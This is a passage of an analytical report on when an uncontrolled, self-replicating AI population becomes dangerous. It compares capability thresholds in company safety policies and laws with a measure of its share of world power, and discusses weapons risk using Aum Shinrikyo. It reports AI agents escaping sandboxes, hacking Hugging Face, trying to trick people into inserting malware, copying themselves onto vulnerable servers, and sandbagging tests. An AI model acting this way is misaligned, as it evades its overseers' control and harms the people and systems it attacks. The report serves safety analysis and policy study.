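# When a rogue AI population becomes dangerous: fixed capability thresholds and share of world power

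## What a rogue AI population is and what the two views claim

A rogue AI population is a group of AI systems that run, obtain resources and increase in number under no one's authority. Such a population was still hypothetical in October 2026, though some of the events that could lead to one had already happened. Unlike ordinary software, a rogue population would have no owner who could switch it off, so people would have to find its members and shut them down despite any resistance.

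There are two main views on when a rogue AI population becomes dangerous. The first is that it becomes dangerous once its members can do some particular thing, such as help a person build a mass-casualty weapon or carry out AI research without human help. The second is that the danger depends on the population's power, meaning how much of the world's computing capacity, wealth and skilled labour it holds compared with the defenders. The defenders are the governments, companies and other people who oppose the population, and the AI systems that work for them.

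### Models, copies and compute

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers produce by training the model on large amounts of data. The file does nothing until someone loads it onto computer chips and runs it, a step called inference. The model usually also needs software that supplies instructions, memory and tools such as a web browser. The model and this software together make up an AI system. An agent is an AI system that takes many actions in a row to complete a task.

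*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of advanced AI, defines an agent as having replicated itself only when it has put its weights, application code and runtime environment (the supporting software that the code needs) onto another machine, and the replica works. Here, "copy" means a complete, running replica of this kind. Weights on an idle disk are not a copy, though one stored file can be the source of any number of copies.

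Compute, the processing power of chips and the time available on them, limits how many copies can run and how fast each one works, so 10,000 copies on household gadgets would get much less done than 10,000 on specialised datacentre chips. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, looked at whether small models could spread across internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. They expect such a replicator to be slow, with its numbers doubling over days, but difficult to shut down because it would have no central point of failure.

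A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so a model can lose the label without changing. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, so a rogue population built on it would not need to steal the weights from a developer.

### What makes an AI system rogue

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of any developer, owner or authority, meaning that none of them can direct or stop it. The definition applies regardless of why the system came to be outside their control.

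Some experts dislike the word "rogue" because it suggests a motive. In Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, a cyber security expert attributes such an escape to the people who designed the test, who rewarded reaching an objective, relaxed some of the usual security controls, and underestimated how good the model would be at finding an unexpected route. "Capability is not the same thing as intent", the expert argues. This is a fair complaint about headlines, but it has less force against a definition that refers only to control. Under that definition, a system that nobody can stop is rogue whether the cause was deceiving its operators, following a careless instruction to the letter, or a bug. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how investigators might use public information to detect AI systems outside human control, also warns against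 reading human intentions into them. The study excludes AI systems that human attackers direct.

That exclusion leaves a borderline case because people can now build AI agents into worms, malicious programs that spread between computers on their own. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes worms that people release deliberately from agents that replicate on their own initiative. Under the definition used here, a worm is a weapon while its maker controls it and becomes rogue once the maker can no longer direct it or call it back, even if someone released it deliberately.

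A rogue population consists of all the active rogue AI systems that can help to add or sustain further ones, for instance by breaking into new machines, paying for servers or restarting copies that have crashed. A single runaway agent that sends spam until its hosting bill goes unpaid is a rogue AI, but not a meaningful population. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a population might form. One or more agents gain the ability to copy themselves, secure compute and evade shutdown, and the resulting group outlives the task it was deployed for. The framework also includes a less dramatic origin, in which an organisation may believe it has decommissioned some of its agents when they are still running, using up resources and taking actions that outsiders can trace to the organisation but that no one there oversees.

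### Which events create a rogue population

News coverage in 2026 used "rogue AI" for quite different events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts them into four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and infiltration from within.

Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's computer. Sourbut compares it to the existing threat from criminals, viruses and phishing, which cause trillions of dollars of damage a year but are still largely manageable, in good part because defenders find and patch weaknesses at least as soon as attackers find them. Breaking out means escaping the environment in which an operator has confined the system, such as a sealed-off test network.

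In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the incident. OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, covers systems that left controlled environments and then attempted intrusions and phishing and tried to plant malware. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had tried to trick people into putting malware into an open-source software project during the institute's own tests.

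Neither breaking in nor breaking out is enough to create a rogue population. As long as the model runs on chips that its developer controls, the developer can stop it, however far the agent's actions have reached across the internet. After a full escape, the model runs on machines where nobody with authority over it can shut it down. A single escaped copy is one rogue AI, and it becomes a population if it can find more machines and start more copies on them.

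Infiltration from inside the developer could have the same result without any copy escaping. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* uses the term "rogue deployment" for cases such as an AI system running unmonitored in its own developer's datacentre. These copies would start with some of the best chips in the world, whereas an escaped copy might have to rely on whatever computers it could break into or rent.

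In October 2026, Sourbut described full escape and infiltration as hypothetical but perhaps not far off. The technical obstacles to escape had shrunk quickly. *Signals in the Noise*, from June 2026, still relied on a 2025 benchmark whose creators had found that frontier models could do many of the component tasks of self-replication but posed no credible threat of it. By October, Zhou and Freeman reported that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified evaluations. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they combined them. Based on past trends, they estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. Simplified evaluations leave out difficulties that an escaped system would meet, so these results show that the skill exists but not how long a real population would last.

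### What "dangerous" can mean

The bar for calling an AI system dangerous can be very low. The OECD register counts an event as an incident if it involves unauthorised access and an attempt to cause harm, even if somebody contained the attack before it did damage. Official definitions of "loss of control" set other bars, which differ from one another. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the term for risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large group of experts, uses it only for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, illustrate the difference with an AI coding tool that deleted a company's working database after explicit instructions to change nothing. This arguably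 meets the European definition, but it does not meet the report's, because regaining control was easy.

To get past this disagreement, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on the risks of future AI. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, 12 of which were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They then rated the 12 on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping both the AI system and any process it has already started. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of falling dominoes midway, which is a different task from standing the fallen ones back up. They used these ratings to define three degrees of loss of control.

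| Degree | Severity | Persistence | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience | Easy to stop, at little or no cost | Below about $1.4 billion in losses |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but possible | From about $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal, such as human extinction | Permanent | An existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential |

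The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US Department of Homeland Security assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that sum for inflation. They found no number in the literature for the upper boundary and drew it for illustration. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell under bounded loss of control and four under strict loss of control. None fell under deviation, which the researchers conclude should not count as loss of control.

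The taxonomy has a gap for rogue populations. Stix and colleagues measured both severity and persistence by economic damage, and gave each scenario the same estimate on both scales. They acknowledge that the two need not match. A rogue population could easily be persistent without being severe, if nobody managed to clear out its thousands of copies but they did only modest harm each year. Such a population would be too persistent to be a deviation and might do too little damage to count as bounded loss of control.

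Two outcomes, which cut across the three degrees, will be more useful from here on. A *lasting nuisance* is a rogue population that defenders cannot remove, or cannot remove without sacrifices they are unwilling to make, but whose harm societies can absorb, as they absorb cybercrime now. It could cost well over $1.4 billion a year and still be a nuisance. A *catastrophe* is harm on the scale of events that, in the words of US law, "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", or anything worse, including extinction. The line between them is not sharp, and a nuisance could grow into a catastrophe.

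"Dangerous", with nothing added, will mean able to cause a catastrophe. A population can be dangerous in this sense before it has hurt anybody.

### The two views as formulas

On the absolute view, a rogue population is dangerous when

c ≥ c*

Here c is the ability of the rogue population's members at some named task, and c* is the absolute threshold, a fixed level of that ability. Evaluators can measure c by testing the model, without information about anyone else. The threshold stays the same even as the defenders' technology improves. Several AI companies' safety policies contain thresholds of roughly this form.

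On the relative view, a rogue population is dangerous when

R / D ≥ r*

R is the power of the rogue population, D is the power of the defenders in the same units, and r* is the relative threshold. R depends on how capable the copies are, but also on how many there are, how fast they run, and how much money and equipment they control. Anything that strengthens the defenders lowers the ratio R/D. If everyone outside the rogue population counts as a defender, the rogue population's share of world power is R / (R + D). A ratio of 1 to 9 is then a share of 10%, and a ratio of 1 to 1 is a share of 50%.

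Suppose that 10,000 copies of one model are running under nobody's control in 2026, and that the same copies are still running on the same hardware in 2029. The model scores 60 on a test of some hazardous skill. Let the unit of power be the work that one copy does in a day. The defenders, people and AI systems together, can do the work of 1 million copies in 2026. By 2029 they have more chips and better models and can do the work of 100 million. The threshold c* is a score of 50, and r* is 0.5%. All of these numbers are invented.

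| | 2026 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability, c | 60 | 60 |
| Rogue power, R | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Defenders' power, D | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Ratio, R / D | 1% | 0.01% |
| Absolute view (c* = 50) | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| Relative view (r* = 0.5%) | Dangerous | Not dangerous |

The population is dangerous in 2026 on both views, but in 2029 it is dangerous only on the absolute view, although nothing about the rogue copies has changed. If c* were 70 instead of 50, the population would never be dangerous on the absolute view, but it would still be dangerous in 2026 on the relative view. If the defenders had to switch off most of their own AI systems in 2029, and their power fell to the work of 2 million copies, the ratio would return to 0.5% and the same 10,000 copies would again be dangerous on the relative view.

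## Fixed capability thresholds in company policies and law

The largest AI companies use fixed thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Their safety policies name an ability, describe how staff will test for it, and list the safeguards required once a model has it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares these policies, defines capability thresholds as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require robust new safeguards. Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, also state conditions under which they would halt development.

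### From a test result to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each dangerous capability it tracks. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI commits not to release it without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a new kind and needs safeguards even during development. Both levels refer to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

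Before a release, staff run automated tests with pass marks set in advance. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, because an attacker might find a way around the released model's refusals. If the committee that reviews the results wants more evidence, it can ask for deeper work, such as testing by outside experts or laboratory studies. A score can suggest that a model has crossed a threshold, but the company's leadership makes the final decision after the committee gives its recommendation.

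On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company's framework required it to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company applied its strictest security rules to work on Astra, monitored all use of the model with tools, and kept many tasks paused until they met the new standard. The monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covered.

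On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed Astra's Critical rating. Given suitable tools and access, the model could discover flaws that nobody knew about in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them, with no need for human guidance along the way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company released the model two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Crossing the threshold had slowed the work and changed the safeguards, but it did not prevent the release.

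### The weapons and research thresholds

The table paraphrases the thresholds in the three policies that matter most here. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect in July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from April. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

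| Company | Chemical and biological weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | *Known weapons:* the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage. *New weapons:* the model can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. | The model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. |
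| OpenAI | *High:* the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. *Critical:* it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the full engineering process without human intervention. | *High:* the model has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. *Critical:* it is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months. |
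| Google | The model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. This level also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. | *Acceleration:* use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. *Automation:* it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. |

The weapons thresholds describe what someone could do with the model's help. Several of the research thresholds describe events at a company or across the industry, so they are much harder to test for. Anthropic counts progress as doubled when one year brings as much as two years would have at the normal pace. If normal progress multiplied "effective" computing power by 9 each year, doubled progress would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. In July 2026 the company added that the threshold does not apply if progress is steady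 or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic wants to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

Google relies partly on records of its own progress for the same purpose, because it thinks no outsider is likely to put much more effort into AI research than it does. It also expects the acceleration to come more from groups of models built into a company's working methods than from any single model. An escaped copy would leave most of those models and methods behind. A later section covers whether it could still do dangerous research.

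### Catastrophic risk in law

The laws specify the harms companies must guard against but largely let companies choose their own capability thresholds. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

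New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a somewhat different test. It defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that drew heavily on California's law.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets no casualty threshold. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code names self-replication as one possible source of loss of control. Companies then define their own risk tiers based on what a model can do. The AI Act, the law behind the code, defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard moves as models improve. It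 depends on how models compare with one another, not on how strong anyone's defences are.

These legal thresholds are low compared with those in the company policies. An incident that killed 60 people could count as catastrophic under California law but fall far short of OpenAI's "severe harm". Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with the statutory definitions in separate documents. California's definition covers a model that escapes control, which makes it more relevant to rogue populations than most of the company thresholds. But its single-incident rule could exclude a population that stole $5 billion a year through many small thefts.

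### How replication lost its place

Autonomous replication was one of the first abilities that companies treated as a warning sign. Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, made it a trigger for stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Version 2.0, from October 2024, made it a "checkpoint" instead. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would not automatically have to apply them.

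According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but later decided that replication, at the levels it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3. Version 3.0 removed replication from the relevant thresholds altogether in February 2026, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The July 2026 version has no threshold for replication. Of its four thresholds, two cover weapons, one covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one covers automated research.

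OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it split its older Model Autonomy category into three. Self-improvement became a tracked category, with thresholds that can delay a release. Long-range autonomy and "autonomous replication and adaptation" became research categories, which the company studies without setting such thresholds. OpenAI said it had not yet worked out how these abilities would lead to severe harm in enough detail to track them fully. It left open making replication a tracked category later.

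OpenAI's definition narrows this category further. It covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, obtain resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, but only if it can do so without abilities that OpenAI tracks in other categories. A population that spread by hacking would therefore belong at least partly under cybersecurity. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but it means that no single threshold describes a rogue population as a whole.

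Google's policy has moved in the same direction. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists autonomy as a domain in the company's May 2024 framework. The April 2026 version has no autonomy domain, but it has an early-warning level for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and work out relevant facts about where it is running. Without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out that a model at this level would significantly undermine human control.

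By then replication had become much easier to demonstrate. The May 2026 self-replication study tested whether an AI agent, told to do so, could break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of an open-weight model there. Success rates rose quickly between generations:

| Model | Released | Runs with a working copy, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
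| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model instead. Some open-weight models copied themselves, and the best succeeded in 33% of runs. In one trial, a single instruction led to a chain of three successful copies on rented machines in different countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each target had one easily exploited flaw and no other defences. The self-replication study tested whether models could replicate when asked, not whether they would choose to.

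These results don't refute Anthropic's reason for dropping the trigger, which was that replication at this level does too little harm to justify the safeguards. They are a bigger problem for OpenAI, because they show that at least part of the ability can be measured. But the tests measured success against undefended machines. The same agents would presumably do worse against servers that someone was patching and monitoring, so even the replication score depends on how good the defences are.

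### What a fixed threshold is good for

A fixed capability threshold lets a company act on tests of its own model before anyone outside has used it. To compare a rogue population's power with the world's defences, the company would also need to know how many copies might run, on what hardware, and how well governments and other companies would respond. No single company has that information, and much of it does not exist before release.

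A fixed threshold also gives companies time to prepare. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels so that it can respond before the next full assessment. Safeguards such as better protection for model weights can take months to build, so a company that waited until a rogue population was visibly gaining on its opponents would start far too late.

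Companies also have a harder time arguing that a model hasn't crossed a fixed threshold. If a company must add safeguards once novices can get meaningful help with a known biological weapon, it has to dispute the test results to release its model without them. Under a rule that requires safeguards once attackers would outmatch defenders, the company can make hopeful assumptions about the defenders that outsiders will struggle to disprove.

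This advantage depends on good tests, which are getting harder to find. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it could no longer easily rule out that its models had crossed the AI-research threshold then in force, and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it liked. OpenAI treats any one-off test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and instructions may bring out more later. It also studies sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a safety test than it would in real use. Sandbagging is a particular problem for rogue AI because the system being tested may have a reason to hide its abilities.

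The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A rogue AI population could fail to meet the last condition for a long time. It might grow slowly and do little harm at first, and at every stage somebody could argue there was still time to deal with it.

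### Where comparison enters anyway

The weapons thresholds are mostly about uplift, the increase in someone's ability to do harm over the tools they already have. In its simplest form,

uplift = p(success with the model) − p(success with the baseline tools)

where p is a probability. The result depends on the choice of baseline, and the companies choose differently. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. Anthropic, for new weapons, gives as an example a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google uses a world without generative AI.

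All of these baselines are frozen, so uplift works as an absolute threshold even though it is defined as a comparison. In an invented example, someone with 2021 tools has a 1% chance of building a weapon, three successive models raise the chance to 3%, 5% and 7%, and a company's threshold is an uplift of 5 percentage points. Measured against the 2021 tools, the third model adds 6 points and crosses the threshold. If each model were measured against the one before it, with the first measured against the 2021 tools, each would add only 2 points and none would cross, even though the chance of building a weapon has risen sevenfold.

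Comparison with rivals affects what companies do more directly. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google can consider whether other public models have the same abilities with weaker protection, since its own release would then add little risk.

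Anthropic has gone further in making its response depend on other developers. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds, or had passed one and had the required safeguards. The 2026 rewrite separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not promise to do by itself. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It still commits to delaying development as needed if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained.

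The same policy limits the use of this reasoning. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous too, both the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. The company also commits to acknowledging when a model's risk is significant in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk rivals already create.

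Comparing a company's models with its rivals' models is different from comparing a rogue population with its opponents. Suppose a careless developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model. The next company can truthfully say that its release adds less risk than it would have a month earlier. But a rogue population has also gained a new source of copies, so its potential power, R, has risen. The defenders can use the model too, so R/D might rise or fall. A marginal-risk clause can therefore permit weaker safeguards while the overall danger is growing.

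Google does consider defences directly in some of its reasoning about how well to protect a model's weights. It advises against stronger protection for models that cross its cyber threshold, because automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage from a leak. It thinks a leak of weapons-capable weights could be very damaging, because defences against some of those weapons are hard to build. It still recommends the same security level in both cases, because the people such a model would help most with weapons are unlikely to be able to steal the weights.

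The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, would build such comparisons into the tests. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* lists six things that a test of dangerous abilities should measure:

1. the harmful outcome, and the point at which it becomes feasible;
2. who the actor is, and what skills and resources they already have;
3. which obstacle the model removes or weakens;
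4. how much it changes speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the expertise needed;
5. what human involvement and physical limits remain;
6. whether the same ability may also strengthen the defence.

Most company tests focus on the third and fourth items. The absolute and relative views differ on the sixth, because an ability that helps both sides may leave the balance between them unchanged. CSIS gives examples from cybersecurity. In a US government competition, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. How much such abilities help defenders depends on whether they have the models, staff and time to use them, which a test of the model can't measure.

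OpenAI has also started to describe cyber risk in relative terms. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may be temporary. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". This is a relative threshold in principle, but it compares AI with humans alone, while the relative view also includes the AI systems that work for humans.

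### Misuse by people and rogue populations

The weapons thresholds were plainly written with human users in mind. They refer to novices, small groups and well-funded teams, and the tests measure how much further such people could get with the model's help. A rogue population would already have whatever knowledge the model contains, but it would have no hands or laboratory, so it would need to hire, deceive or otherwise enlist people who do. Measuring how much a model helps a novice gives little indication of how hard that would be. A model could cross the threshold because it explains procedures well to a person at a bench, and still be unable to get anyone to carry them out on its behalf. The next section covers whether weapons ability is enough to make even a small population dangerous.

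Many of the safeguards don't work against a rogue population either. Refusals, filters, user checks and account bans all depend on a company controlling access to the model. Once a copy is running on someone else's machine, there is no account to ban, and whoever or whatever controls the copy may be able to train it not to refuse. The most useful protection against a rogue population is preventing escape, and the policies are more helpful there. Google notes that its measures against the theft of weights also protect against a model copying itself to outside computers.

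Each policy does partly address AI acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI considers separate safeguards for malicious users and for misaligned models. One way to show that a model is safe despite possible misalignment is to show that it cannot carry out harmful tasks alone. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, where sabotage could make a later catastrophe more likely. This threshold fits infiltration from inside a developer better than a population scattered across the internet, which would start with far less access and trust.

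The measurement of ability carries over most readily to a rogue population. If testers find that a model can discover flaws in well-protected systems, a rogue copy of it will have that skill too, as long as it has suitable tools and enough computing power. But the thresholds rate a model, so the result is the same whether ten copies escape or ten million. Google comes closest to addressing this in the explanation of its highest research threshold. It refers to what an actor, "or AI systems", could achieve with adequate computational resources, and warns that the result could be catastrophic without an effective defence.

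## Mass-casualty weapons: whether a small population is enough

Weapons that could kill millions of people are the best case for an absolute threshold. A hundred copies of a model could not outspend the world's governments, but if they could start a pandemic they might not need to. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some weapons could kill millions and cost little enough for a small group to make.
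2. AI can supply the expertise that small groups lack.
3. Defenders cannot stop every attempt, even with far greater resources.
4. A rogue population with this ability is therefore dangerous at any share of world power.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this argument its general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines a history in which physicists discover that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Scientists might try to keep these "easy nukes" secret, but others would soon make the same discovery, and if governments confiscated batteries and glass, some people would hide theirs. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would then destroy many cities. Bostrom thinks it was luck that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched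 uranium, which are very hard to produce.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes by individuals and small groups, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

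A more destructive weapon can be harder to make and still cause a catastrophe. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. If the same five people could instead produce a disease that kills billions after a single release, he expects that some group would make and release it within a few years. Contagious disease is the weapon that matters most for a small rogue population, because the damage it does depends very little on how much the attacker owns.

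Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

A rogue population could be dangerous without being able to take over the world. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) distinguishes two levels of advantage. A decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term, is enough for "complete world domination". A major strategic advantage is enough to pose a catastrophic risk, which Sotala defines as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale and at least ten million deaths. An AI system that wrecked civilisation and destroyed itself in the process would have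 had a major advantage but not a decisive one.

The argument for an absolute threshold needs only a major advantage. But Sotala also points out that the level of biological weapons skill that poses a major risk depends on how good the world's defences are, which makes the threshold partly relative.

### Which weapons are cheap enough

The cost of a weapon consists roughly of expertise and materials, and AI mainly reduces the cost of expertise. In a hypothetical example, one weapon costs $10 million, including $9 million for experts, and another costs $10 billion, including $1 billion for experts. If AI made expertise free, the first would cost $1 million and the second would still cost $9 billion. Nuclear weapons resemble the second, because expert advice doesn't remove the need for enrichment plants. Biological weapons are closer to the first.

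A given level of AI expertise also needs less computing power as algorithms become more efficient, so a rogue population could have the same skill with fewer chips.

Whether a cheap weapon could kill millions is less certain. Natural pandemics have done so, but no small group has. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior American politicians and scholars predicted after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack that terrorists would use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon to cause mass casualties within five or ten years. No such attack on the scale they feared followed. That should lower confidence that these weapons are easy to obtain, although the groups of that period had no AI to help them.

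A newly designed disease is even more speculative. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and a laboratory confirmed that it worked. They also stress that a new genetic sequence is not necessarily dangerous, because a pathogen would need several harmful traits at once to cause large-scale damage.

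### What Aum Shinrikyo lacked

According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons programme known outside a government. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. US Senate investigators estimated that it had 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide and more than $1 billion in assets (study republished on a blog as *The Aum Shinrikyo yoga cult*, 2013). The cult spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral research in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

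In 1990, after a humiliating election defeat, the cult tried to make botulinum toxin, a powerful bacterial poison. It made an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid and sprayed large amounts from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport, Japan's parliament and other targets. Apparently nobody fell ill. In 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of one of its buildings and later from a truck. Some birds and pets may have died, but Bleek found no sign of harm to people, including the cult members who had inhaled the material.

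The cult's chemical weapons worked better. It released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) gives the most detailed account of why the biological programme failed, drawing on interviews with former members, some on death row. Bleek uses this research to conclude that the cult probably never obtained a harmful strain of either bacterium. Even with one, it would probably have failed because of its crude production and poor spraying equipment. The programme's head was a virologist with little practical experience of bacteria, which Danzig said take "a hands-on feel" to grow. Senior members also exaggerated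 their projects' progress to please the cult's leader.

Japanese police could have stopped the programme much earlier. Neighbours complained about the smell of the anthrax spraying and officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Yet CNAS reports that even occasional police action led the cult to shelve its weapons work several times.

An AI adviser might have told Aum that its bacteria were harmless and helped it avoid some of its other mistakes. It is less clear that good advice would have fixed careless work or stopped members from lying to their leader. Bleek thinks Aum would still have failed if any one of the causes had been removed.

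Aum had people, buildings and money but too little expertise. A small rogue AI population would have almost the opposite problem, with expertise but too few people, buildings and funds, and any supplier or recruit it approached might report it. Aum relied on an inner circle of about a dozen people who had committed serious crimes together, and an AI system might struggle to secure that kind of loyalty. It might not always need such loyal helpers, though. Bleek thinks that ordinary members of the cult often helped at the weapons facilities without knowing what they were for.

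### What the uplift studies found

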